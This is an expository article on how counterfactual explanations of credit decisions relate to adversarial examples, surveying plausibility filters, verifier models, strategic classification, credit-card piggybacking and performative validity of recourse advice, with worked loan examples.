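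Freiesleben's main argument against equating counterfactual explanations with adversarial examples is a thought experiment about a model that always gives the right answer. One can still search for the smallest change to a record that flips the model's decision, and the result explains where the decision boundary lies. But no change can make this model give a wrong answer, so it has counterfactual explanations and no adversarial examples.

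### Freiesleben's definitions

Write y(x) for the true label of a record x, the decision that would have been correct. With h(x) for the model's decision and d for a distance, as before, Freiesleben defines four terms:

- A record x′ is an alternative to x if h(x′) ≠ h(x).
- It is a counterfactual if no other alternative is closer to x.
- It is misclassified if h(x′) ≠ y(x′).
- It is an adversarial if it is a misclassified alternative and d(x, x′) < r, where r is a limit that suits the attacker.

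A counterfactual explanation presents a counterfactual in a form that a person can understand.

For the applicant at (1, 1), with the ℓ1 distance and r = 2.5, the record (2, 1) is the counterfactual, at a distance of 1. The record (1, 3) is an alternative but not a counterfactual, because it is farther away, at a distance of 2. If people at (2, 1) repay and people at (1, 3) default, only (1, 3) is an adversarial example. If people at (2, 1) also default, (2, 1) is both a counterfactual and an adversarial example. The definitions therefore allow overlap, but they no longer make the two terms synonyms.

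The definitions also treat distance differently. A counterfactual has to be as close as possible to the original record, because a more distant one can suggest causes that played no part. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that income 2 and accounts 3 would have led to approval. That is true, since (2, 3) scores 4 + 3 − 5 = 2, but either change alone would have been enough. In Freiesleben's example, the applicant's sex has also changed in the distant record, so the applicant would naturally conclude that sex mattered, even if the model ignores it. An attacker doesn't need the closest record and may prefer one well past the boundary, because such attacks tend to work on other models too.

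Freiesleben calls this second difference minor, and it is a poor way to tell explanations from adversarial examples when the goal is advice. A lender who adds a safety margin is no longer giving the closest record, so by the strict definition the lender has stopped giving counterfactual explanations, even though the advice has probably improved. The distinction therefore has to depend mainly on whether the model misclassifies the changed record.

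### A label that nobody has observed

A person can usually tell the true label of a photograph by looking at it. The true label for a loan application is whether the applicant repays, which nobody knows when the lender decides, and nobody finds out later if the lender refuses. A changed record is even harder to label because it describes a situation that the applicant has not yet been in.

Freiesleben concedes that true labels are often expensive or unknown, and suggests using a causal test instead, under which a change is adversarial if it alters the decision through features that do not affect the outcome. Browne and Swift go further, arguing that when a bank uses a prediction to decide who gets credit, there is no ground truth independent of the decision. Their argument fits refused applicants but is too strong for approved ones, who repay or default regardless of what the model predicted.

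Repayment also depends partly on luck. If nine in ten people at (2, 1) repay, one default there does not show that the model was wrong. Friedbaum and colleagues therefore work with the true probability of repayment, which the model only estimates. They count changes as adversarial when the model is far less accurate on the changed records than on the originals. A lender can eventually check whether changes meet this definition. If the model predicts that 90% of the applicants who followed a piece of advice will repay, and only 60% do, the advice has exploited an error, although no single record proves it.

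Another difficulty is that a model can classify a false record correctly and still be wrong about the person who submitted it. Freiesleben's applicant invents two pets. The imaginary bank's past loans link pets to repayment, perhaps because pets are expensive and their owners tend to earn more, so people who really own that many pets may well repay. If they do, the model classifies the record correctly but is wrong about the applicant. Similarly, if an applicant who earns 1 declares an income of 2, and people who earn 2 do repay, the record (2, 1) is correctly classified, but the false declaration is still an attack.

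The criterion therefore detects a lie only if the true label is defined for the applicant rather than the row. Even then, it fails to flag an applicant who lies but would have repaid anyway, because the approval is correct. An auditor does better to ask separately whether the row describes the applicant truthfully and whether people it truthfully describes repay.

### Features with names

Browne and Swift argue instead that a change explains a decision only if the changed features mean something to the person who receives the explanation. On this view, "you would have got the loan with a higher income" is an explanation and "the network would have said 'car' if this pixel had been redder" is not, even though the same calculation can produce both.

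This test works well for pixels but hardly separates explanations from model errors in a table, where nearly every column has a name. A column for pets is as easy to understand as one for income. Some columns fail the test, such as a composite score that the lender buys from another company, and the loan rule's units would need translating before anyone could act on "raise accounts by 0.4". But most changes that exploit a model's mistakes would pass.

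In Browne and Swift's view, a counterfactual showing that race or age decided a job application explains the decision, even if it only explains why the decision deserves no respect. A changed record can therefore be a good explanation and also reveal a model error. The two conflict only when a lender recommends the change.

Freiesleben objects that if meaning made the difference, people attacking tables would use methods designed for explanations. Some have devised their own instead. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) direct the attack towards features that experts consider irrelevant. In the loan example, suppose loan officers watch income closely and barely look at accounts, so an attacker counts each unit of income as 4 units of visibility and each unit of accounts as 1. Raising income by 1, to (2, 1), then adds 4 units of visibility,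 and raising accounts by 2, to (1, 3), adds 2. The attacker chooses (1, 3), whereas a lender using plain ℓ1 would recommend (2, 1). The attacker chose accounts because of what accounts mean to the loan officers, so attackers can target a feature even when it has a meaning.

### Fixed features and actionability

Since none of these criteria is decisive for a loan, methods for generating advice use filters to exclude suspect records. The simplest filter restricts which features may change. In *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples*, Moore, Hammerla and Watkins (2019) ask an expert to mark each feature as free to change, only able to increase, or only able to decrease. Their search follows the gradient of the model's loss, and at every step it zeroes the parts of the gradient that would move a feature in a disallowed direction. This removes advice that would require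 an applicant to become younger or have fewer children.

Without such limits, searches often return impossible advice. Sabu, S and Krishnan (2026), in *PAR*, compare their method with several others, including DiCE, which returns a set of varied counterfactuals. On German Credit, DiCE flipped every decision, but only 0.62% of its records respected the limits on what people can change, compared with 47% on Adult. DiCE lets users set permitted ranges, so these figures may reflect its settings as much as the method itself.

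Holding a feature fixed can increase the distance to the changed record or leave no solution at all. It can also hide discrimination. Moore and colleagues trained a small neural network on German Credit and left the column for sex and marital status free to change. For every woman the model refused, they could produce an approved record with "male" in that column, and they concluded that the model was biased. They would have missed this if they had fixed the column, as a lender giving advice would. An auditor should therefore run the search both with and without the limits.

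Their evidence is suggestive but doesn't prove the point. In the only example of this kind that they print, four other features also changed, including age and length of employment. Freiesleben warns about this situation, in which a record that is not the closest makes sex look like a cause. Changing the column back to "female", keeping the other changes, and running the model again would test this. If the model still approves, sex was not needed for that approval.

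Actionability does nothing about the pets, because anyone can buy a goldfish.

### Plausibility through density

A plausibility filter measures how common the changed record is. Sabu and colleagues build this check into the search. They sort each numerical feature into bins and train two probabilistic circuits, one on cases with the favourable label and one on cases with the unfavourable label. These circuits are networks of sums and products that can calculate the exact probability of any record. A neural network then learns to propose records that the model classifies favourably, that are probable under the first circuit and improbable under the second, and that differ from the original in few features. A local search then undoes unnecessary changes.

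A small example shows what such a filter removes. Suppose the lender has 100 past borrowers who repaid, and rounds their income and accounts to whole numbers. Of these, 50 are at (2, 2), 10 are at (2, 1) and only 1 is at (1, 3). The others are elsewhere. The usual measure is the negative logarithm of the probability, so that a lower number means a more plausible record:

| Record | Score | ℓ1 distance | Share of borrowers who repaid | Negative log |
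|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 1 | 2 | 50% | 0.69 |
| (2, 1) | 0 | 1 | 10% | 2.30 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 2 | 1% | 4.61 |

A filter with a 5% minimum discards (1, 3) and keeps the other two. A search that maximises plausibility goes to (2, 2), which is twice as far away as (2, 1). Bins cause another problem, because "about 2" covers everything from 1.5 up. An applicant who reaches (1.5, 1.5) scores 3 + 1.5 − 5 = −0.5, so a lender whose model uses exact numbers would refuse that applicant.

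The strongest comparison in the study is with LiCE, a 2025 method that uses integer programming to solve a similar problem. The figures for PAR include the local search.

| Data | Method | Decisions flipped | Features changed | Distance | Seconds per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | LiCE | 92.0% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 17.7 |
| Adult | PAR | 98.5% | 3.3 | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| German Credit | LiCE | 99.1% | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
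| German Credit | PAR | 100% | 3.6 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Give Me Some Credit | LiCE | 6.1% | 5.2 | 15.2 | 122.5 |
| Give Me Some Credit | PAR | 99.2% | 2.2 | 6.3 | 1.3 |

PAR is much faster than LiCE, and it works on Give Me Some Credit, where LiCE almost always fails. On the other two tables, PAR's counterfactuals require far more change. Sabu and colleagues also report better plausibility for PAR on all three tables, but they score PAR with a density model for binned data and LiCE with one for the raw data, so the scores aren't comparable. The actionability percentages look inconsistent too. No other method's percentage exceeds its share of flipped decisions, which suggests that a failed flip also counts as a failure of actionability, yet PAR scores 100% even where it flips fewer than 100% of decisions.

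Comparisons within PAR avoid these problems. On German Credit, the local search cut the distance from 10.5 to 6.0 and made the records only slightly less plausible (18.9 against 18.2 on the logarithmic measure). In another test, without local search, the researchers removed the term that rewards approval and kept the two that reward plausibility. The model still approved 87% of the proposed records on Adult. It approved only 18% on Give Me Some Credit and 5% on German Credit, so looking like a good borrower is evidently not enough to get approval on these two datasets.

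Density can also be too coarse a measure, because records are often implausible due to a particular combination of values. In *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2026) represent the links between features as a graph. Experts can supply the links, the method can estimate them from data, and the expert's links take precedence where the two conflict. The search then penalises any record that breaks a link. If accounts normally equal income in the graph, the penalty for accounts is the squared difference between the two, which is 1 for (2, 1), 4 for (1, 3) and 0 for (5/3, 5/3).

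Bobek and colleagues tested their method, DANCE, against seven others on 140 public data sets, estimating the links between features from the data. DANCE ranked significantly best for plausibility and for changing few features. It ranked significantly below Wachter's search and DiCE for diversity, which is how much the suggestions for one person differ from each other. The lower diversity is to be expected, since strong links between features leave fewer ways to change them. The plausibility result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study measured plausibility with the same penalty that DANCE minimises.

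Both kinds of filter push people towards common profiles, which disadvantages applicants whose circumstances are unusual. They are also unlikely to exclude a change such as adding two pets, because a record with two more pets is about as common as one without them.

### Connection to real approved cases

A density filter can accept a record in a region where the model behaves oddly, as long as similar records are common enough. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) propose a different requirement in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*. They call a counterfactual justified if the model gives the same decision along some continuous path from it to a real training case that the model classifies correctly. In practice, they replace the path with a chain of short steps between sampled records.

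Suppose the loan rule has a flaw, and the lender also approves anyone with an income between 0.9 and 1.1 and accounts between 1.4 and 1.5. The applicant at (1, 1) can reach this region by raising accounts by 0.4, the smallest change that leads to approval. But no approved borrower has had such a record, and every path out of the region passes through records that the lender refuses. The record (1, 1.4) therefore fails the requirement, and the smallest change that meets it is to raise income by 1, to (2, 1).

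Laugel and colleagues measured how common such pockets are. For each test case, they found the nearest training case that the model had correctly put in the other class. They then sampled many records within that distance and checked which ones they could connect to real cases. With a random forest on COMPAS, 81% of the test cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby, and on average about 27% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Across all the data sets and models in the main test, the share of test cases with at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby ranged from 29% to 81%.

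These figures describe what a search could run into, but actual searches return fewer unjustified counterfactuals. Laugel and colleagues ran three published explanation methods on the riskiest cases, where at least a quarter of nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On COMPAS, 94% to 98% of the results were justified. The lowest figure in the study, 63%, comes from a small dataset of iris flower measurements. Pockets therefore seem to be a real but modest problem for tabular data, at least with these methods.

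Passing the test is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Every counterfactual from a logistic regression passes, because the model's approved records form one connected region. The invented linear rule would approve an applicant with no income and five accounts, and that record passes because a straight line of approved records connects it to any sensible approved one. Every counterfactual also passes if the model copies the decision of the nearest training case, since each of its regions contains the case that produced it. If one borrower at (1, 1.4) had happened to repay, the pocket would contain a correctly classified case, and every record in it would count as justified.

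The test also has practical drawbacks. It needs the training data, which an outside auditor may not have, and a great many samples when there are many features. Moore and colleagues reject the alternative of skipping the search and showing the applicant a real approved customer's record. Such a record is justified by definition, but they object that it is usually farther from the applicant's own and that disclosing another customer's details may be illegal.

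### A second model as a check

Friedbaum and colleagues accept that a feasible change may still fool the model, so they add a second model, called a verifier, that estimates the probability that two records belong to the same class. They train it on every possible pair of training cases, with each pair labeled "same" or "different". The 1,000 rows of German Credit give a million pairs.

The check compares the verifier's estimate with the one that the original model implies. Suppose the model gives the applicant a 20% chance of repaying and the changed record a 90% chance. The implied probability that both have the same outcome is

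0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

If the verifier outputs 0.30, it roughly matches the model and the advice passes. If it outputs 0.70, it rates the two records as much more alike than the model does, and the change has probably exploited a quirk of the model. The lender sets the largest gap it will tolerate.

Friedbaum and colleagues argue that a change designed to fool the first model should not fool the verifier, because the verifier has a different task. This is plausible when the change exploits an accidental quirk of the first model, but not when it exploits a pattern in the data. Both models learn from the same loans, so if pet owners repaid more often, both will treat owning a pet as a good sign. Friedbaum and colleagues also prove that the verifier's error on new pairs approaches its training error as the dataset grows, but the guarantee is useful only with far more rows than most lenders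 have. For two classes, 30,000 customers and 23 features, as in Default of Credit Card Clients, the main term of the bound is about (2/30,000)^(1/23) = 0.66 before any constants, which is a very weak guarantee for an error measured between 0 and 1.

### Attacks that pass the same filters

The main objection to all these filters is that attackers need believable records too. If an application lists an impossible combination of values, it may fail an automatic check or a loan officer may notice it. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) surveys attacks on tabular models that account for this. Some change only features that can change, keep values within their normal range and stay close to the distribution of the data. Others also preserve the relationships between features. Methods for advice impose much the same conditions. *TabAttackBench* (2025) compares attacks by how hard they are to notice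 as well as by how often they succeed.

Laugel and colleagues mention early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples tend to satisfy their connection requirement. That would be unsurprising. The record (2, 1) passes all these filters whether or not the applicant really earns 2, because it is feasible, reasonably common and connected to real approved borrowers.

Filters reduce the number of model errors that a lender passes on as advice, but they do not repair the model. If the lender stops recommending (1, 1.4), anyone who finds the pocket some other way can still use it.

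### Credit explanations built from attacks

Adversarial attacks and counterfactual explanations overlap enough that some researchers have produced explanations by adding constraints to an attack. One such method, CADEX by Moore and colleagues, ranks the features by the size of the gradient and changes only the top few. For the loan rule, the gradient is 2 for income and 1 for accounts, so a search limited to one feature raises income. To get a second suggestion, CADEX skips income and raises accounts instead.

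One of the German Credit applicants was a 27-year-old woman who had been in her job for less than a year, had an overdrawn account and wanted about 3,100 marks for a new car. CADEX found several sets of changes that would get her approved. In one, she borrowed less over a shorter period, was two years older and had no current account. In another, she had been in her job for at least four years and was buying a used car.

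One suggestion, closing an overdrawn account, is feasible and produces an ordinary record, but it is hard to see why it would make her more likely to repay. It may well reflect a quirk of the model or the data. The other suggestion leaves her age at 27, but she would need over three more years to reach four years in the job. Each value is reasonable by itself, but a rule linking age to employment would have caught the problem.

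Moore and colleagues also tested their explanations on a random forest trained on the same data, and about 86% flipped its decision too. The explanations are therefore less likely to depend on quirks of one neural network. They could still be bad advice, since two models can learn the same misleading pattern, and attackers rely on this kind of transfer. Freiesleben objects that following the gradient does not guarantee finding the closest record, so the results explain less than a true counterfactual would.

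*PermuteAttack* (Hashemi and Fathi, 2020) is a genetic algorithm designed for credit scorecards. It keeps a population of altered records, favours those that raise the score with few, small changes, mixes their features and alters some at random. Each new value comes from another row of the training data, so the algorithm never produces a made-up job category or a fractional number of children. It needs no gradients, so it works on tree ensembles. The combination of values can still be unrealistic, e.g. when the algorithm copies an accounts value of 3 from a rich borrower to an applicant with an income of 1. Hashemi and Fathi add a later step to deal with such combinations.

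Hashemi and Fathi define an attack slightly differently from Freiesleben. They require that the change leave the true label as it was, and assume that small changes do so. Both definitions cover a small change that wins approval for an applicant the lender was right to refuse, because the applicant would still default and the approval is a mistake. If the lender was wrong to refuse, Hashemi and Fathi's definition still covers the change, because the true label remains "repays", but Freiesleben's does not, because the new decision is correct. Freiesleben's definition suits lending better here, since advice that gets a good borrower past a bad refusal is hardly an attack in the ordinary sense.

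Hashemi and Fathi use the same altered records to explain individual decisions and to find where a model performs badly. This is sensible for a bank's own staff, who can treat every altered record as a possible error first and use it as advice only after it has passed some checks.

### A checklist for auditors

An auditor can take the checks in this order, which puts the cheap ones first:

1. Run the lender's model on the changed record and confirm that it approves.
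2. Undo each change separately and drop any that approval does not require.
3. Confirm that the applicant can make the remaining changes. Then repeat the search without limits, to see whether features such as sex affect the decision.
4. Count the past borrowers with similar records, and how many repaid. If the model is not linear, look for a chain of approvals leading to one of those who did.
5. Find out whether the lender verifies the changed features.
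6. Ask for evidence that people who make the change become more likely to repay.

We can apply the list to the applicant at (1, 1), using the 100 borrowers from the density example. We assume that the lender checks income against payslips but accepts whatever applicants write about their accounts.

| Check | Income +1 | Accounts +2 | Both +2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approved | Yes, score 0 | Yes, score 0 | Yes, score 0 |
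| 2. All changes needed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Within reach | With better-paid work | By opening accounts | With some of each |
| 4. Similar borrowers among the 100 who repaid | 10 | 1 | 50 |
| 5. Verified | Yes | No | Income only |
| 6. Evidence on repayment | None yet | None yet | None yet |

Raising accounts alone looks most like a model error. The lender has almost no experience with such borrowers, and anyone can claim accounts they don't have. The lender can truthfully tell the applicant that the model would have approved (1, 3), but should not recommend that change. Raising income alone passes the first five checks. Raising both gives the most typical record, but a third of the 2 missing points comes from the added accounts, and the lender has only the applicant's word that those accounts exist.

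## Testing whether a change improves the outcome or only the score

Whether following a piece of advice makes people more likely to repay is a causal question, which can't be answered from the lender's model or the density of past records. A change is an improvement if it makes the outcome being predicted more likely, and gaming if it raises the score without changing the outcome. Both terms describe a change's effect regardless of motive, so an applicant who opens two accounts in good faith on the lender's advice may still be gaming. For that reason, *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) avoids the word "gaming".

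### Two routes to the same approval

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effects. Suppose that this one describes the invented lender's applicants:

income → repayment ← reliability → accounts

Reliable people are more likely to repay, and banks also offer them more accounts. The lender cannot observe reliability, so it uses the number of accounts as a sign of it, and in past records that number predicts repayment. But opening an account does not make anyone more reliable, so it does not raise their chance of repaying.

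Suppose the true probability of repayment for people as reliable as the applicant at (1, 1) is σ(2·income − 3), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. At an income of 1, this probability is σ(−1), or about 27%. The table lists the true probability of repayment for each of four changes that reach the decision boundary.

| Change | New record | Score | Chance of repayment |
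|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | −2 | 27% |
| Income +1 | (2, 1) | 0 | 73% |
| Accounts +2 | (1, 3) | 0 | 27% |
| Income +0.8, accounts +0.4 | (1.8, 1.4) | 0 | 65% |
| Both +2/3 | (5/3, 5/3) | 0 | 58% |

The four changed records get the same score. Raising income is improvement because it makes repayment more likely, while adding accounts is gaming because it raises only the score. The change with the smallest ℓ2 distance, (0.8, 0.4), combines the two. Its income part adds 1.6 of the 2 missing points and produces all of the gain in repayment, while its accounts part adds only the other 0.4 points. An applicant who made only the income part of the change would be just as likely to repay as one who made both, but would score −0.4 and be refused.

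### Piggybacking on a stranger's credit card

Companies in the United States have sold something close to "accounts +2" by arranging for customers to become authorized users of other people's credit cards. An authorized user may use the account without being liable for the debt. Federal rules require lenders to report such accounts for spouses and to consider them, because women had been unable to get credit when lenders reported joint accounts under the husband's name alone. Lenders generally report all authorized users without saying which are spouses, so scoring models cannot distinguish spouses from other users. Once a new user is reported, the account's whole history appears on that person's record at once, even if it goes back many years.

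*Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) describes how companies began selling this effect in 2007. For a fee, the company finds a stranger with a good account who will add the customer to it in return for a share of the fee. The customer receives neither the card nor the account number. This practice, known as piggybacking, changes only the borrower's record.

*Credit Where None Is Due?* (Brevoort, Avery and Canner, 2013) estimates how far adding one account could raise credit scores. The researchers, all at the Federal Reserve Board, took 232,467 credit records from June 2003 and added to each an account opened in March 1987, with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no missed payments. They then recalculated every score with a model that Federal Reserve staff had built to imitate commercial ones. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers moved up to near-prime, and over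 a third of near-prime borrowers moved up to prime. Scores rose by an average of 6.9 percentile points, and by 22.4 for people whose oldest account was less than two years old. The study was a Federal Reserve working paper before it appeared in a journal.

These figures show piggybacking's best case, since the added account was at the 90th percentile for both age and credit limit. Piggybacking helped much less when the record already contained negative information. Among subprime borrowers with at least two delinquencies in the past two years, only 7.9% reached near-prime.

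The simulation does not show whether people with borrowed histories repay less often than their scores predict, but a study from Rice University and the University of Wisconsin-Madison, reported in Money (2026), provides some evidence. Young adults whose relatives had made them authorized users had scores about 30 points higher than others their age. They were 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind than people who had started with the same score, and 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points more likely if the borrowed history was long. Strangers who pay for an account may differ from relatives, so these figures don't apply directly to them.

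Some scoring models ignore authorized-user accounts. But when Avery and colleagues rebuilt their model without these accounts, it predicted slightly worse (57.0 against 57.1 on a standard measure of how well a score separates good borrowers from bad). The loss was generally larger for people with few accounts of their own. For ordinary authorized users, the account is a weak but real sign of how they will behave, so a feature can improve prediction even when advising people to change it would be useless.

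### A game with two moves

Strategic classification, named after a 2016 paper by Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters, treats the situation as a game. The lender first publishes a rule, and each applicant then changes their record if approval is worth more to them than the expense and effort of the change. Dalvi and colleagues describe a similar game, in which a spammer disguises a message only when doing so is profitable. Most early work assumed that every change was manipulation, so the lender's best rule was one that resisted all changes.

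Chen, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, separate features into three types: immutable, improvable and manipulable. Immutable features cannot change. Changing an improvable feature alters the true outcome, while changing a manipulable feature does not. They treat features with unknown effects as manipulable. In their game, a refusal is worth −1 and an approval +1, so an applicant will give up as much as 2 units of payoff to turn a refusal into an approval.

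In their experiments they made manipulation cheaper than improvement. With their weights, a change in the loan example costs √(δ₁² + 0.2·δ₂²), where δ₁ is the change in income and δ₂ the change in accounts. The applicant at (1, 1) then has these options:

| Features the applicant may change | Cheapest change | Cost | Chance of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | (1, 0) | 1 | 73% |
| Accounts only | (0, 2) | 0.89 | 27% |
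| Both | (0.44, 1.11) | 0.67 | 47% |

An applicant who is free to choose will change both income and accounts, and more than half of the 2 points will come from accounts. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that applicants will exploit any linear rule that gives weight to a manipulable feature. They also prove that anyone who can get approved through improvement alone can still get approved when manipulation is possible, but that some people can get approved only when manipulation is possible. For example, someone with no income and no accounts scores −5. Raising income alone would cost that person 2.5, which is more than approval is worth, but changing both features would cost 1.67.

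The game assumes that applicants know the rule exactly and that the lender knows how difficult or expensive it is for them to change their features. Neither is likely, and experiments on disclosing decision rules better show how people act on partial knowledge. But a lender that issues counterfactual explanations gives applicants some of the missing knowledge. If its search uses a distance that counts changes to accounts as small, it will recommend gaming to people who would not have thought of it.

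### Searching for the cheapest improvement

The search can target repayment instead of the score. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods that differ mainly in their target. A counterfactual explanation gives the easiest new record to reach that the model approves. Causal recourse gives the easiest action after which the model will probably approve, allowing for the action's side effects. Improvement-focused causal recourse, which König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup developed, gives the easiest action after which the applicant will probably have the desired outcome.

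Side effects can make an action more effective than it looks. Suppose banks offer an extra half unit of accounts for each additional unit of income. Raising income by 0.8 then adds 0.4 units of accounts without further effort, so the applicant reaches (1.8, 1.4) by acting only on income. But causal recourse still aims to change the model's decision. If a unit of accounts takes a quarter of the effort of a unit of income, adding 2 units of accounts takes 0.5 units of effort and raising income by 0.8 takes 0.8, so causal recourse recommends adding accounts.

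Improvement-focused recourse never recommends them. For the original diagram, the lender computes it in four steps:

1. List the causes of repayment that the applicant can change. Here that is income.
2. Choose a target probability of repayment, say 75%.
3. For each possible action, estimate the probability that this applicant would repay after taking it.
4. Among the actions that reach the target, choose the cheapest.

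A probability of 75% requires 2·income − 3 to be at least ln 3, which is 1.10, so income has to be at least 2.05. The advice is to raise income by 1.05. The new record scores 0.10, and the lender approves it.

With a target of 50%, the method would recommend an income of 1.5. That record scores −1, so the lender would refuse someone who followed its advice in full. König and colleagues point out that improvement-focused recourse reverses the decision with high probability when the lender's model is accurate. The loan rule isn't accurate for people with one account. It refuses them until their income reaches 2, although they are more likely than not to repay once their income is just above 1.5. The lender should therefore run its model on the new record, as with any other advice.

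Step 3 uses the causal knowledge and has two versions. The individualised version needs a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that calculate each variable from its causes and a noise term for everything unobserved. The lender estimates the applicant's noise terms from their present record, then changes income in the equations and recalculates the rest. The other version needs only the diagram, but it uses the average effect of the action among similar people, which is less accurate for the individual.

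Even the simpler version requires strong assumptions. In the loan diagram, reliability has no arrow to income, so comparing people who earn 1 with people who earn 2 gives the effect of income. If reliable people also earned more, the same comparison would mix the effect of income with the effect of reliability. The lender would see that 73% of people at (2, 1) repay and expect the same of the applicant after a pay rise, even though part of that figure would be due to reliability, which a pay rise does not increase.

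### Why good advice can make decisions less accurate

Advice can make every follower more likely to repay and still make the lender's decisions worse. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven measure decision quality by the share of wrong decisions, treating the refusal of someone who would have repaid as equally bad as the approval of someone who defaults. They keep the model fixed and consider two extreme cases. In the compliant case, people who change their records repay as often as people who already had those records. In the defiant case, they repay as often as they did before the change.

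Their first theorem assumes that the lender's model is the most accurate possible, that people on its decision boundary have an even chance of the good outcome, and that larger changes are harder to make, so people who follow the advice stop at the boundary. Under these assumptions, if anyone follows the advice, the share of wrong decisions rises in both cases.

People with one account show why. The most accurate rule approves them from an income of 1.5, where exactly 50% repay. It refuses an applicant with an income of 1, and that refusal is wrong 27% of the time. The recourse advice is to raise income to 1.5. If the applicant really earns that much, the lender approves and is wrong 50% of the time, because recourse has moved the applicant to a point where the model's prediction is no better than chance. If the applicant only claims to earn it, the approval is wrong 73% of the time.

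The theorem doesn't apply to the original loan rule because the rule's boundary isn't at even odds. For people with one account, the boundary is at an income of 2, and an applicant who truly reaches it repays with a probability of 73%. The lender is wrong 27% of the time after the advice, the same as before. A lender can avoid some of the loss in the same way by building a margin into its advice.

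Fokkema and colleagues also consider a lender that expects everyone within a certain distance of the boundary to follow the advice, and moves the boundary by that distance. For example, if it expects people to raise their incomes by up to 0.5, it moves the cutoff from 1.5 to 2. The lender then approves the same people as it would have without recourse, but those with incomes between 1.5 and 2 must first reach 2. In the compliant case, doing so makes them better borrowers, and the lender makes fewer errors. In the defiant case, they default as often as before, so their effort is wasted.

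The experiments assumed the compliant case. Nobody in the data sets had followed any advice, so Fokkema and colleagues trained a separate model to supply the outcomes. They tried ten classifiers and three recourse methods on census records, and the average error rose in 28 of the 30 combinations. With Wachter's method, it rose from 21% to 30% for logistic regression but fell from 15% to 5% for boosted trees. On Give Me Some Credit, where only 7% of cases are in the unfavourable class, the estimates were too noisy to show whether the error rose or fell.

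Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial and needs rethinking. That is fair as a conclusion about accuracy, but accuracy leaves out much of what recourse is for. The applicant who reached an income of 1.5 nearly doubled their chance of repaying, and the error count does not capture that improvement. Lender and applicant would also weigh a default and a mistaken refusal differently, a case the researchers leave to later work.

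### Refitting the model after people respond

Lenders refit their models from time to time. If many applicants follow advice, their records enter the data, and the refitted model may no longer favor the recommended changes. König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if the refitted model still accepts the people the original would have accepted, however much of the new data comes from applicants who followed the advice.

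Suppose a larger lender uses the same loan rule and, when it refits its model, approves a record if at least half the people with that record have repaid. It has lent to 100 people at (1, 3), and 60 of them repaid, because they had earned their accounts by being reliable. Then 100 applicants from (1, 1) follow advice to add two accounts each, and 27 repay. That makes 87 repayments from 200 loans, or 43.5%, so the lender's next model refuses (1, 3). Even 44 such applicants, repaying at the same rate, would have been enough to cause the refusal. The next reliable person with three accounts is also refused, despite never having asked for advice. If the 100 applicants had raised their incomes to 2 instead, 73 would have repaid, in line with earlier borrowers at (2, 1), and refitting would not have changed the rule.

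König and colleagues' own example is a company that screens applicants for software engineering jobs. A master's degree teaches skills, so it is a cause of being qualified. Activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, is an effect of being qualified, and tools exist that fake it. Their main theorem says that if there are no hidden common causes and the refitted model is as accurate as possible, advice can become invalid for only two reasons. Either it tells people to change an effect of the outcome, or the decision about whom to advise, and what to advise, depends on such an effect. (The loan diagram does have a hidden common cause, reliability, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it, but the failure is of the same kind.)

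The second reason is less obvious because it can undermine even advice to get a degree. In one of their constructed cases, half the applicants have a degree, and an unobserved trait, autonomy, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. People are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.55 without a degree, or above 0.45 with one. GitHub activity distinguishes qualified from unqualified people among those without a degree, but everyone with a degree has it. The company therefore rejects only people without a degree whose autonomy is at most 0.55. If they all get degrees, only those with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified. That is 18% of them, compared with 55% of the people who already had degrees, yet both groups now have the same record. If followers supply a fifth of the new data, the share of qualified people with that record drops to 43%, and the company starts rejecting everyone who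 has it.

Two conditions rule this out for advice that leaves effects alone. In the first, the unobserved influences are drawn afresh after the advice, as with a patient's mood on a different day. In the second, they stay the same, and the records before and after the advice give the same information about them. This holds for linear equations with added noise, among others. Under either condition, improvement-focused recourse stays valid, while recourse from the other two methods may not.

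König and colleagues tested the methods on five kinds of simulated data and on a model of college grades fitted to real students. They refitted each model on data in which a third of the cases came from people who had followed the advice. For college grades, acceptance among these people fell by nearly 80% with counterfactual explanations and causal recourse. With improvement-focused recourse, acceptance did not change in any setting, including some that the theory doesn't cover. But each setting had one cause and one effect, and the researchers made the effect easier to change, so the first two methods were bound to choose it. The results show how badly advice to change an effect can fail, but give little evidence of how often ordinary searches produce it.

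Fokkema and colleagues look at the same events from the lender's side, and their findings are compatible with these. An applicant who truly raises their income to 1.5 under the most accurate rule has an even chance of repaying, which is just enough to stay approved after refitting. The advice is valid, but the lender is wrong about such applicants more often than when it refused them.

### Where repeated refitting settles

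People respond to the refitted model too, which leads to another round of refitting. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies where this repeated refitting ends. It assumes a linear score, a known linear causal model and a cost that grows with the square of the change. Each person takes the action that maximises the rise in score minus the cost. A model is performatively stable if refitting it on data collected after people respond to it returns the same model.

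Repeated refitting reaches a stable model if people respond weakly enough, specifically if κ < γ/(βΛ). κ sets how far people move for a given reward, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, β limits how fast its gradient can change, and Λ is larger when the causal links are stronger and the actions are easier.

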